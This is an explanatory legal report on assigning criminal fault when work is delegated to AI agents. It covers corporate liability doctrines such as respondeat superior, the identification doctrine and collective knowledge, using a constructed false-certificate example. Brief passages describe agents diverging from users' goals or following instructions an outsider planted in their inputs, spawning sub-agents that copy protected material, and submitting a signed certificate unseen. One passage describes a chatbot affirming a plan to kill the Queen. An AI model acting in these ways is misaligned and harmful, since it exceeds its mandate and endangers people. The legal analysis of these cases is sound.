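# Assigning criminal fault when decisions are spread across AI systems and people

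## How criminal law assigns fault, and what delegating to AI changes

Criminal law punishes conduct that society considers blameworthy, and it normally judges each defendant separately. For most serious offences, the prosecution must prove that the defendant did what the offence forbids and did so with a blameworthy state of mind. This test is harder to apply to companies, where one person may do the act while another knows the facts that make it criminal. It is harder still to apply when people delegate tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps and take actions in the world with little supervision. An agent may carry out a task in a way that would be a crime if a person had done it, even though no human had the state of mind the offence requires.

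Two older doctrines might deal with such cases. One adds together what a company's employees know, and the other treats a deceived or innocent go-between as the instrument of the person using him. Both extend the ordinary rules of fault, so this report covers those rules first.

### Act and mind

The actus reus is the forbidden part of an offence, and it covers conduct, circumstances and results. Theft, for example, requires taking something (conduct) that belongs to another person (circumstance), and homicide requires a death (result). The mens rea is the mental part, such as intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that the law requires both parts because punishment is severe. A conviction can take away a person's liberty, so societies mostly reserve it for people who did wrong deliberately rather than those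 who did harm by accident.

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, defines four mental states, listed here from most to least culpable. A contractor who demolishes a building and kills someone inside acts purposely if the death is his aim. He acts knowingly if he only wants the site cleared but is practically certain that someone is inside. He is reckless if a neighbour has told him that people sometimes sleep there and he goes ahead without looking, because he consciously disregards a serious risk. He is negligent if he never considers that someone might be inside but a careful contractor would have. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the drafters meant these four terms to replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning.

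The Code requires the specified mental state for each material element of the offence. For an offence of knowingly making a false statement, the defendant must have known that the statement was false, not just that he was making it. US federal law often goes further, treating a person as acting "willfully" only if he also knew that his conduct was unlawful. But courts often treat wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of a fact one suspects, as knowledge.

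The act and the guilty mind must belong to the same defendant because the mental element is meant to identify someone who chose to do wrong. A person who does the forbidden thing in ignorance has made no such choice, and a person who knows the relevant facts but takes no part has usually done nothing forbidden. Combining one person's act with another's knowledge would create a culprit who does not exist. The law does hold people responsible for each other's acts when they conspire or when one helps another, but it requires a guilty mind in each of them. Under the American rule, as Just Security describes it, an accomplice must act with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed. These forms of liability therefore don't reach two colleagues who know nothing of each other's work.

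### How a company becomes guilty

A company has no mind in the ordinary sense, so a court can convict it of a crime requiring mens rea only by attributing a person's mental state to it. American and English courts differ on whose mental state counts.

The American rule is respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). A company is liable for an employee's offence if the employee committed it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The rule came from civil law, and the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to federal criminal law in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad had published a rate of 23 cents per hundred pounds for sugar shipped from New York to Detroit. Its traffic managers agreed by letter to refund 5 cents of that rate to one Detroit dealer, to keep the dealer from shipping by water. The Elkins Act,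 a federal statute of 1903, made such rebates a crime. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the company $108,000.

The railroad objected that the fine punished innocent shareholders, who had authorised no crime. The Supreme Court answered mainly with policy arguments. The company profited from the rebates and could act only through its agents, and the rebate laws had proved ineffective while only individuals faced punishment. The Court thought it was going "only a step farther" than the civil rule. The step was limited because the Court attributed to the railroad the knowledge and purposes of particular managers, who knew the published rate and meant to undercut it. According to Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, prosecutors today must therefore prove that at least one employee satisfied every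 element of the offence, including the mental element, although in the 1987 Bank of New England case a federal appeals court approved adding up what several employees knew.

Under the identification doctrine in English law, a company has the guilty mind only of certain senior people. The leading authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). A poster in a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a shilling below the usual price. When the marked packs ran out, an assistant filled the shelf with ordinary ones and did not tell the manager, Mr Clement. Clement wrote "all special offers O.K." in his daily record without checking the shelf, and a pensioner who was charged full price complained. The offence needed no guilty mind, but a defendant could avoid conviction by proving that someone else was to blame and that the defendant had taken all reasonable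 precautions. The Lords therefore had to decide whether Clement's carelessness counted as Tesco's own.

The shop manager's fault was not the company's. Lord Reid reasoned that someone who directs a company acts "as the company", so that "his mind is the mind of the company", whereas subordinates carry out orders from above even when they have some discretion. The board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers count as the company, as does anyone to whom the board has given full discretion over part of its functions, but a shop manager does not. Counsel for the prosecution had warned of the consequences with an example of three supermarkets in neighbouring towns, each with sixty staff, one run by its owner, one by the managing director of a small company, and one by a Tesco manager. For the same lapse, the first two businesses would be convicted and the third acquitted.

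The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, official guidance for England and Wales, describes the test as a search for the company's "directing mind and will", and warns that even a director does not automatically qualify for every purpose. Parliament extended the rule to cover senior managers for economic crimes in 2023 and, as the law firm Osborne Clarke reports, for all offences from 29 June 2026. The senior manager must still have committed the offence. The two countries differ on whose guilt counts, but under either rule the company is guilty only if one person is guilty of the whole offence.

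Legislatures can avoid the problem by dropping the mental element, as they do for many regulatory offences. In the Tesco case, Lord Reid said that prosecutors often cannot enforce a statute if they must prove a guilty mind, but that without this requirement courts convict people who are entirely blameless, "an injustice which brings the law into disrepute".

### The responsibility gap

These rules assume that someone was in control and knew enough. Andreas Matthias doubted that this would stay true, and his paper *The responsibility gap* (2004) named the problem. A responsibility gap arises when a harm would normally call for someone to be responsible, but nobody meets the conditions. For Matthias, the person must have control, meaning the freedom to choose among alternatives, and must know the particular facts surrounding the action.

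With an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who is responsible. It describes what the machine will do, and so passes control from the maker to the operator. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles do not normally explode. Matthias gives the example of a lift in an office tower that learns from the traffic in the building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. Nobody ordered the lift to do that. Its maker may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall in the long run, but the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, and the maker can no longer predict what it will do at a particular time. The error is not a defect in the usual sense either, because a system that learns by trial and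 error has to make some errors. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give such machines up, and unjust to blame people for machine behaviour they could not control.

The argument for a responsibility gap is weaker for some criminal offences than for others. Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together, including civil liability, and sets aside statistical knowledge in a footnote. In his view, knowing that nearly all lifts perform well does not help settle who is responsible, because it is no guarantee against errors. That seems right for intent but wrong for recklessness, which consists in awareness of a serious risk. A maker can know that one lift in a thousand will trap somebody without knowing which one. The gap should therefore be widest for offences that require intent or knowledge, and narrower for those with lower fault requirements. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and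 Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that autonomous systems need not create a gap at all.

The problem of many hands is older and can arise without machines. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it that name in 1980, writing about public officials, to describe cases where so many people contribute to a decision that none of them seems answerable for the result. Each contributor may understand their own part, and a better-run organisation might have put the parts together in time. That would not have helped with Matthias's lift, because nobody foresaw any part of what happened.

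An AI agent can produce both problems at once. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent works under layers of instruction: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, text the model itself generates, and output from other agents and software tools. The agent may depart from the user's request because it makes a mistake, because its goals differ from the user's, or because an outsider has planted instructions in material it reads.

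### Three gaps

There are three ways delegating to an AI agent can leave no one criminally liable for an offence, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The knowledge that an offence requires may be divided. One employee knows one fact, another knows a second, and perhaps a third is stored in a computer system that nobody consulted. The collective knowledge doctrine is meant to address this problem by treating a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know.

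Sometimes, by contrast, one person has the whole guilty mind and somebody else performs the act. A man gives a courier a bomb and tells him the parcel contains books. The courier is blameless, and under the rule of innocent agency the man is as guilty as if he had delivered the bomb himself. The law is less clear when the go-between is software, or a person the software has hired.

The hardest cases arise when an AI agent does something nobody intended. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates further agents, which copy protected material on a huge scale. The example concerns civil liability for copyright infringement, but it applies equally well to crime. Nobody used the agent to do wrong, and there is no knowledge spread across several people that could be combined to establish fault.

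When no one intended the harm, the lower levels of fault can still support serious charges. Just Security gives the example of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. She did not want the neighbour to die. But the dogs had threatened people or other animals about thirty times, and she kept walking them through the building without muzzles even though she admitted she was too weak to control them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the California Supreme Court later explained that the charge required awareness of endangering another person's life, "no more, and no less". By contrast, after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Whether anyone can be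 held criminally responsible for an AI agent's unintended act will often depend on what a developer or user knew about the danger beforehand.

### The false certificate

The rest of the discussion uses one constructed example. It adds an AI agent to a hypothetical that Nyquist and colleagues based loosely on a real case against the company Westinghouse Savannah River.

A company must certify to a government agency that it has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee A signs a false certificate, believing it to be true. Employee B, in another department, knows about the conflict but not about the certificate. The AI agent that drafted the certificate for A had processed a file that showed the conflict. The federal offence of making a false statement to the government requires that the defendant act knowingly and willfully.

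| | The certificate | The conflict of interest | Missing for the offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Signed it | Did not know of it | Knowledge that the statement was false |
| Employee B | Did not know of it | Knew of it | The act, and any intent that someone make a false statement |
| AI agent | Drafted it | Had processed a file showing it | Legal personhood, and a mind that the law recognises |

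Neither employee is guilty, so the prosecution has no offence to attribute to the company under respondeat superior. The English rule would give the same result even if A and B were board members, because neither would have committed the offence. A may have been careless in not checking, but this crime requires a more serious form of fault than carelessness.

Without the agent, this would be a familiar case of many hands. No person knew both the statement and the fact that made it false, but both passed through the agent, a single system that the company had assigned to this task. Whether the company therefore knew the statement was false is a separate question from whether the agent itself is guilty. Under current law, the agent cannot be guilty. Mukherjee and Chang describe AI as property, with no rights or duties, and say that federal criminal law applies to legal persons. Idaho and Utah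 have statutes that expressly deny AI personhood.

Krook shows how odd the result can be. In 2021 a young man climbed into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a companion chatbot his plan, and one of its replies was "That's very wise". Krook thinks a human friend who wrote the same words would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The court sentenced the man but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

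Small changes to the facts about the certificate change who is at fault. If A suspected a conflict and told the agent not to open the contractor's file, A is wilfully blind and may well be guilty. If B learned of the certificate and quietly removed the file so that A would sign a falsehood, B has the guilty mind and has used A, and perhaps the agent too, to make the false statement. If A asked only for the paperwork to be finished by Friday, and the agent wrote the certificate, attached A's electronic signature and sent it to the government without showing it to anyone, A did not even make the statement in any ordinary sense.

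## The case for adding up what a company's employees know

The collective knowledge doctrine lets a court treat the company in the certificate example as knowing both what employee A signed and the conflict of interest that only employee B knew about. American judges developed the doctrine in prosecutions of trucking companies, and a bank prosecution in the 1980s made it famous.

### The trucking cases

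The early cases were about paperwork. In *United States v. Sawyer Transport, Inc* (1971), a trucking company continued to allow false logs to be filed after a government employee warned it about violations. One employee knew about the logs and another knew other relevant facts, but neither knew what the other knew. The federal trial court in Minnesota rejected this excuse because both worked for the company, so the company had the knowledge of both. The court quoted a 1951 appeal decision, *Inland Freight Lines*, in which no single agent had received both the logs and the reports.

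The Western District of Virginia's *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C., Inc.* (1974) is more instructive because the verdict depended on which facts the judge added together. Federal rules forbade a trucking company to "require or permit" a driver to drive when illness made it unsafe, and a knowing and wilful breach was a crime. T.I.M.E.-D.C. had more than 170 drivers at its terminal in Winchester, Virginia, and absences there were costing it money. Around the start of September 1972, it began sending letters to any driver who called in sick without medical proof, recording the absence as unexcused. It posted no notice of the policy, so drivers heard of it only when they rang the dispatcher.

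On 8 September the wife of a driver named Loring Nail phoned to say he had hurt his back. When Nail learned that he would get a letter, he said he had too many years of service to receive another, and he drove to Baltimore and back. Six weeks later Carlton Brown's wife reported that he had an ear infection. Brown also called back and asked to work after all. He drove 110 miles towards Knoxville, stopped to inspect his truck, vomited, and could not go on.

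The judge found that both men had been unfit to drive, and the same dispatcher had taken the calls about both. Yet he acquitted the company over Nail and convicted it over Brown, fining it $100. In the weeks between the two incidents, the drivers' union had filed a grievance about the letters. The company learned from the grievance how much the letters worried its drivers, and a worried driver's offer to work after all was poor evidence that he was well. Together with the phone calls, that was enough for the company to know that Brown was unfit. The judge held that a company "cannot plead innocence" on the ground that no single employee had all the information.

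He also had to find that the company acted wilfully. For this kind of regulatory offence, he required only disregard of the rule or plain indifference to it, not an evil purpose. He found this in the company's "hands-off" attitude, which left compliance almost entirely to the drivers.

The decision is weaker authority for adding up employees' knowledge than its best-known passage suggests. The judge also took from the earlier trucking cases the principle that a company knows of a violation if it had the means to detect it. That principle goes well beyond combining employees' knowledge, because it covers facts that no employee knew.

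### The Bank of New England case

In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit applied the idea to a bank. Federal law required banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. Wilful failure to report was a crime, and it was a felony if it was part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a regular customer named James McDonough went to the bank's Prudential branch and handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. Each time, the teller gave him a single sum of more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

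Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and two head tellers, Patricia Murphy and Carol Orlandella. The jury convicted only the bank, on 31 counts.

The bank argued, among other defences, that its failure to report was an accident or a mistake, so the jury had to decide whether the bank knew that several small cheques could make up one reportable withdrawal. The trial judge said the bank knew this if any employee had learned it in the course of the job. He said the jury could also add up what different employees knew. If employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, then "the bank knows them all".

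On appeal, the bank objected that this invited the jury to convict it for negligently running a poor communications network. The First Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that a company's acts are the acts of its employees at work, and that what they learn at work is the company's knowledge. Companies divide their duties into small components and give them to different people, and the sum of what those people know is the company's knowledge of the operation. Because the bank had the divided structure common to all large corporations, the court called the instruction "not only proper but necessary".

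The instruction combined what employees A, B and C each knew about the legal rule. Later accounts often misdescribe this. *Corporate Criminal Minds*, by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis (2016), and *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, by Connor Elliott, both describe separate tellers each handling part of a withdrawal, but according to the opinion, one teller handed over all the cash in one motion.

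A conviction required a wilful failure to report as well as knowledge. The judge again gave the jury two options. It could find that one employee had wilfully failed to file, or that the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations, judging by how it trained and checked on its staff. The First Circuit found enough evidence of wilfulness and pointed first to a head teller, Murphy. A former teller had testified that Murphy knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately filed nothing because McDonough was "a good customer".

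Nyquist and colleagues, who are corporate defence lawyers, conclude that the conviction rested on respondeat superior and did not depend on adding employees' knowledge together. They seem to be right about knowledge. The head tellers knew both how McDonough withdrew his money and what the bank had to report, and an auditor had discussed multiple transactions with them, so the jury could have found knowledge without the instruction that the First Circuit approved. The opinion is less clear about intent. Murphy's choice concerned one occasion out of 31, and the same jury had acquitted her of aiding the offence. The court also said that staff suspected McDonough of dodging the reports, and that the jury could have found flagrant indifference in their failure even to ask whether his withdrawals were reportable.

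Commentators disagree about how many other courts have adopted the doctrine. Elliott writes that most federal appeals courts have, while Diamantis counts only a minority of courts. W. Robert Thomas, in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad*, notes that several appeals courts have rejected it in passing, and sees little reason to think it is good law, if it ever was. Nyquist and colleagues report that in June 2025 the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division told prosecutors in foreign bribery cases to focus on individual misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories". The case for the doctrine is therefore largely an argument about what the law should be.

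### Arguments for the doctrine

One argument for adding up what employees know is that a company then gains no protection by dividing the knowledge among them, because the total stays the same. If a company is guilty only when a single employee knows everything, it can protect itself by making sure that nobody does. Elliott calls this an obvious hole in the ordinary rule, since managers could divide their staff into units so that no one had full knowledge of the company's illegal acts. Diamantis similarly objects that rules based only on what senior people know, such as the English identification doctrine, give immunity to companies that keep senior staff uninformed, whether "through neglect or design".

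The doctrine may not be needed when managers separate people on purpose, although the argument for it sounds strongest there. A manager who keeps two departments apart so that neither will discover a crime probably has a guilty mind of his own. Nyquist and colleagues, who criticize the doctrine, accept that courts are reluctant to let companies shield themselves by deliberately dividing up knowledge. The doctrine makes more difference when nobody planned the ignorance. Diamantis describes how channels of communication decay without anyone intending it: people misunderstand their jobs, forget things, get on badly with a colleague, or protect themselves. A company saves money by not repairing those channels, and under respondeat superior it may also escape conviction. But these are also the cases in which it is hardest to say that anyone behaved like a criminal.

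The doctrine is also limited because it gives a company a reason to connect the information it has, but not to collect more. For example, a company that never asks about conflicts of interest has no information about them to combine.

Another argument starts from how companies divide work. A sole trader who signed the certificate and handled relations with the contractor would know that the certificate was false. A large company splits the two jobs because specialists do them faster and better. It benefits from A's and B's work together, and the government receives the certificate as one statement from one company. The First Circuit relied on this symmetry between conduct and knowledge. If the law assembles a company's conduct from the acts of many employees, it seems odd to require that a single employee hold all the relevant knowledge.

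Thomas supports the idea with work by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit on how a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. His example is an appeal court where three judges vote on three questions and each is outvoted on a different one. People see nothing mysterious in calling the three resulting answers the court's view, although no judge agrees with all of them.

However, the comparison supports something narrower than the jury instruction in the bank case. The judges vote under a procedure that turns their opinions into a decision, whereas the false certificate went out because no procedure combined A's knowledge with B's. Thomas himself says the models are meant to capture more than a "brute aggregation of partial beliefs". The models are a good reason to hold a company to the conclusions its own procedures reach, but it takes a further argument to hold it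 to conclusions it could have reached and did not.

Thomas mainly argues that respondeat superior is too narrow, a fault he calls underbreadth. Critics have complained for a century that the rule is too broad, because one rogue employee can make a blameless company guilty. Thomas replies that it also misses wrongs that belong to the organisation, because it requires that one employee committed the whole offence. Organisations exist to combine the work of many people, so their wrongs will often combine the acts of many people too. If a board votes to bribe a foreign official, no single director has passed the vote. Thomas expects such cases to become more common as companies hand decisions to machine-learning systems, whose outputs nobody can trace to one person's contribution.

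Thomas adds that respondeat superior reverses ordinary judgements of blame. People readily blame BP for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed eleven workers, without first identifying a guilty employee. In the five years before the explosion, regulators had recorded 760 egregious or wilful safety violations by BP, 97 percent of the industry's total. Another company, DocX, forged more than a million documents used in home foreclosures. Its president designed the scheme and taped forged signatures to employees' desks for them to copy. Thomas suggests that people blame the company less when they learn this, because it looks like her tool. Yet respondeat superior requires a guilty employee like her before the company can be guilty.

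Diamantis describes a ferry that set sail with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 passengers. The ferry company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, but it was acquitted of manslaughter because no single employee had been careless enough to be guilty of it.

The ferry case is strong evidence that the law has a gap, but weaker evidence that a collective knowledge doctrine would fill it. Manslaughter there required gross negligence, and a dozen small lapses do not obviously add up to a gross one. Thomas treats divided knowledge as only one kind of divided wrong, and an updated collective knowledge doctrine as one of several possible reforms. He concedes that any expansion might catch too many companies, but thinks this is easier to live with than a law that leaves wrongs out. Prosecutors can drop weak cases, and large companies can afford good lawyers,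 but prosecutors cannot lawfully charge a wrong that the law does not cover.

### The false certificate under the doctrine

A court applying the doctrine to the certificate would first ask how A and B learned what they knew, because the instruction in the bank case covered only what employees know within the scope of their jobs. A signed the certificate as part of the job, so A's knowledge of it counts. B's knowledge of the conflict also counts if B learned of it while managing the contractor, but probably not if B heard about it outside work.

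The court would then attribute each piece to the company. Through A, the company knows that it has told the government there is no conflict of interest. Through B, it knows that there is one. Put side by side, the two facts show that the certificate is false, and the company therefore made a statement that it knew to be false, although this thought never occurred to anyone who worked there. (Whether the file that the AI agent processed adds anything to the sum is a separate question.)

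The last step is an inference, and here it is trivial. It would be less trivial if B knew only that a colleague's spouse owned shares in a holding company, and a lawyer would have needed an afternoon to work out that this was a conflict. The company would then know the premises, but it would be a stretch to say it knew the conclusion.

Even in the simple version, the company is not yet guilty, because the defendant must also have acted willfully and the doctrine establishes only knowledge. A meant to file a true certificate, and B had no intention regarding it. Neither intended to deceive, so there is no such intent to combine. To convict, a court would have to accept collective intent as well, holding that a company that knows all these facts must also have meant to mislead. As Nyquist and colleagues observe, courts have generally refused to take this step, which would hold a company to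 a lower standard of fault than a person charged with the same crime.

Diamantis, a critic of the doctrine, gives a logical reason for adding up employees' knowledge but not their intentions. Whatever a person knows is true, so what different employees know can never conflict, and a court can combine it. But if a teller intends to leave a report unfiled and her supervisor intends every report to be filed, their intentions do conflict, and the doctrine gives no way to decide what the bank intended.

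The result depends on the offence. If the statute required only that someone knowingly submitted a false certificate, adding up what A and B knew would be enough. A duty like the bank's is an intermediate case, because a court may accept indifference to the duty as wilfulness. Nyquist and colleagues find three features in the line of cases that took this route: a specific regulatory duty to act, a reading of "willfully" that includes disregard or plain indifference, and facts that suggested more than an innocent or negligent mistake. The false certificate case has none of these on the facts given. The third might be present if managers had known for years that staff signed such certificates without checking, but the offence would still require more than indifference.

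### How wilful blindness differs

Wilful blindness also allows a court to find knowledge where nobody knew all the facts, and lawyers sometimes confuse it with aggregation. A wilfully blind person lacks the knowledge and is to blame for choosing not to get it. When a court aggregates, as Elliott points out, the employees do have the knowledge between them, but nobody has put it together. None of them need have suspected anything or avoided finding out.

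The trial judge in the bank case instructed the jury on wilful blindness and aggregation separately. She said that it could infer knowledge if the bank had consciously avoided learning about the reporting requirements, and then turned to adding up what employees A, B and C knew. Other lawyers have since tried to merge the two ideas. Elliott describes a 1997 article in which Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued that the bank case and its predecessors had implicitly allowed aggregation only where the company was wilfully blind. The First Circuit had taken a similar approach in 1993. Thomas reports that it attributed the bank's professed ignorance to "deliberate blindness".

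Elliott thinks this reading contradicts itself, because a company that already knows everything its employees know cannot also be avoiding that knowledge. There is no contradiction if the wilfully blind person is a particular manager, who suspects what two departments would find if they shared information and keeps them apart. But then the manager's guilty mind may be enough to convict the company under respondeat superior, without adding up what its employees know. The hard case is a company whose structure hides information although no individual arranged it that way. If courts insist on wilful blindness there, Elliott writes, they must either guess at the company's state of mind from evidence about its culture or acquit it.

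In the version of the certificate example where A told the AI agent not to open the contractor's file, a prosecutor could rely on A's wilful blindness even if B did not exist. In the original version, A had no suspicions and B hid nothing, so a prosecutor could prove that the company knew the certificate was false only by adding together what the two had learned at work.

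## The objection that adding up knowledge convicts the innocent, and the narrower rules offered in reply

In the certificate example, neither employee did anything a criminal court would punish, because A believed the statement A signed and B hid nothing. Critics of the collective knowledge doctrine conclude that a court should acquit the company too, and several American courts have accepted at least part of their reasoning. The legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Alexander Sarch share many of the critics' worries but propose narrower rules that would still let a court add up employees' knowledge in some cases.

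### The critics' case

Suppose one employee knows about a conflict of interest and another, unaware of it, signs a false certificate in good faith. If their knowledge is added together, the company has lied to the government. Critics object that this makes the company guilty even though neither employee did anything wrong. In their view, the company's only fault was failing to put the two employees in touch, which is at most carelessness in handling information.

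Criminal law treats carelessness as a lesser fault than knowledge and punishes it less, if at all. In *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein warned that adding up employees' knowledge would lead to "a criminal conviction for simple negligence, and not intentional wrongdoing" (quoted in Diamantis, *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, 2019). They doubted that Congress intended this when it wrote "knowingly" into a statute. A legislature that wants to punish companies for poor internal communication can create an offence of negligence, with a penalty suited to that lesser fault.

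Under the doctrine, the prosecution also has to prove less when the defendant is a company. Suppose a sole trader reads about the conflict in a long report in March and signs the certificate in October without making the connection. He had both facts, but he did not knowingly make a false statement, because it never occurred to him that it was false. A company would be guilty if one employee knew one of those facts and another employee knew the other. It is hard to see why an employer should lose a defence that a person in the same position would have.

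The burden of gathering employees' knowledge grows with the workforce. Walmart had 2.2 million employees when Diamantis wrote, and no system could bring together everything they learned at work. In 1992 a federal court in Pennsylvania, in a civil dispute over insurance for chemical contamination, said that treating a company as knowing everything its employees know, down to "the most recently hired recruit", would probably paralyse it. Hagemann and Grinstein predicted that even law-abiding companies would need "massive and unwieldy preventative measures". If those measures failed, the fine would fall on shareholders, employees and creditors whom nobody had shown to be guilty. The Supreme Court rejected a similar objection in the 1909 railroad case, but the managers in that case had known what they were doing.

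### What courts have refused to add up

Most of the decisions limiting the doctrine come from civil cases, where the defendant risked having to pay money but not being convicted of a crime. Nyquist and colleagues collect these decisions and find that judges have been more willing to combine employees' knowledge than to infer a guilty state of mind from the combined knowledge.

In *First Equity Corp. v. Standard & Poor's Corp.* (1988), a civil suit in a federal court in New York, nobody disputed that a company may be charged with the collective knowledge of its employees. But the court refused to treat the company as culpable if the guilty state of mind was "possessed by no single employee". A federal court in Pennsylvania made the same distinction in a criminal case, *United States v. LBS Bank-New York, Inc.* (1990). In a footnote, it accepted that a company has the combined knowledge of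 its employees, but added that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly", meaning that employees' states of mind cannot be added together to show that the company had the purpose of breaking the law or bringing about a forbidden result.

Two federal appeals courts objected to combining innocent knowledge even where the law required only that the defendant act "knowingly". Both were civil cases under the False Claims Act, which makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money liable for penalties and triple damages. In the Westinghouse Savannah River case (2003), on which the certificate example is loosely based, the Fourth Circuit rejected an argument for a jury instruction that would have allowed the "cobbling together of pieces of 'innocent' knowledge".

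The D.C. Circuit gave fuller reasons in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010). It thought that collective knowledge imposed liability for "a type of loose constructive knowledge", meaning knowledge that the law attributes to a defendant who may not have it. In the court's view, this did not fit the language, structure or purpose of the Act. The court objected in particular to establishing a guilty mind by combining pieces of knowledge held by officials who "never had contact with each other".

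If separate pieces of innocent knowledge are not enough for damages, it seems they should not be enough for a conviction. But the False Claims Act defines "knowing" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a court can sometimes hold a company liable for badly mishandling information without aggregating knowledge. Under a criminal statute that requires actual knowledge, the only similar alternative is wilful blindness. Refusing to aggregate therefore leaves a larger gap in criminal law, although critics of aggregation would say the legislature chose this gap.

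These civil decisions also leave room for liability when a company deliberately separates information. According to Nyquist and colleagues, courts have refused to merely combine innocent knowledge where no evidence showed that the company had intentionally kept it apart. Some courts have recognised that a plaintiff could in theory prove deliberate indifference if a company's structure prevented it from learning the relevant facts.

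### Two juries in the PG&E case

The criminal prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California energy company, came closer to accepting collective intent. The government accused it of knowingly and willfully violating the Pipeline Safety Act. The grand jury, which decided whether to bring charges, and the trial jury, which decided whether the company was guilty, received different instructions.

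The prosecutor told the grand jury that it could charge PG&E based on "the actions of all of its employees", without identifying one employee whose guilt could be attributed to the company. PG&E asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that no court had ever combined employees' intent to prove that a company acted willfully. In December 2015 the federal court for the Northern District of California refused. It said the question was whether several employees' "knowledge and disregarding of" a legal duty could together show that the company had willfully violated it. The prosecutor had not asked the grand jury to "aggregate innocent pieces of information", the court said.

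That ruling is weaker support for collective intent than it might seem. A court may dismiss charges over an error in grand jury proceedings only if the error prejudiced the defendant, so the judge applied a test that was very lenient toward the prosecution. In July 2016 the same court told the trial jury that it could find PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had done so.

The lawyer Steve Solow, quoted by Diamantis and by Nyquist and colleagues, wrote in October 2016 that PG&E was the first adjudicated case in decades to hold a company liable on a theory of collective intent. Nyquist and colleagues disagree, and the trial instruction supports them. The prosecution obtained its charges on a collective theory, but to convict, the jury had to find that an employee had acted willfully.

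A second Californian case that year left the matter unsettled. The government had charged FedEx with conspiring with online pharmacies to deliver illegal prescriptions, and FedEx objected that the grand jury had received instructions on "collective mens rea". The court refused to dismiss the charges, partly because FedEx had not shown that the instructions covered intent as well as knowledge. Even the government seems to have read them as covering only knowledge.

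### The Justice Department steps back

In 2025 the US Justice Department moved away from prosecutions based on divided knowledge. In its 9 June guidelines on foreign bribery, the department told prosecutors not to "attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". The next day Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, spoke against collective knowledge theories.

In December, Galeotti and the Deputy Attorney General, Todd Blanche, put the policy more broadly, saying that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual whose conduct can fairly be attributed to it. Galeotti allowed for exceptions, but specifically said that the Department did not want to hold companies liable for knowledge scattered among their staff.

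In March 2026, Nyquist and colleagues wrote that the Department was probably giving up collective intent in particular. They saw little practical difference from existing law, since courts had generally rejected the idea. But the policy can change, and the time limit for bringing charges may run beyond the current administration. They also advised companies to avoid seeming to take advantage of their departments' isolation, because a prosecutor might treat it as deliberate, or argue that the company's own policies show a guilty state of mind without reference to any employee's.

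The December policy largely removes the doctrine from the cases for which it was designed. If prosecutors can charge an individual whose guilt also counts as the company's, they do not need to add up what anyone else knew. W. Robert Thomas argued that a broad rule is tolerable because prosecutors can drop weak cases. The policy shows that prosecutors can use this discretion, but it screens cases by whether an individual is guilty, and the wrongs that worry Thomas involve no guilty individual.

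### Information and knowledge

Diamantis agrees that the doctrine reaches too far, but thinks its critics have missed part of the reason. In his opening example, someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asks whether you have at least five dollars. Most people cannot say at once. The total is $4.94, so the answer is no, but you did not know that until you added the amounts, even though you had all the information from the start.

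A company can be in the same position. Diamantis imagines a bank teller who knows that a customer withdrew $5,500, and a teller at another branch who knows of another $5,500 withdrawal. Neither knows that it is the same customer. A third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions totalling more than $10,000. One customer has withdrawn $11,000, so the bank must file a report, but adding up what the three employees know gives the bank only three separate facts. To see that a report is due, someone still has to match the names, add the amounts and compare the total with the threshold.

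Diamantis, in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, calls a doctrine that attributes only the three facts to the bank "entirely toothless", because it adds hardly anything to respondeat superior. He calls the alternative, attributing to the bank whatever follows from those facts, "worryingly permissive", because infinitely many conclusions follow from any set of facts and no person or company can draw them all. He argues that courts state the toothless version and then apply the permissive one, perhaps without noticing. His main example is the Bank of New England case. He again misdescribes its facts, but the distinction does not depend on them.

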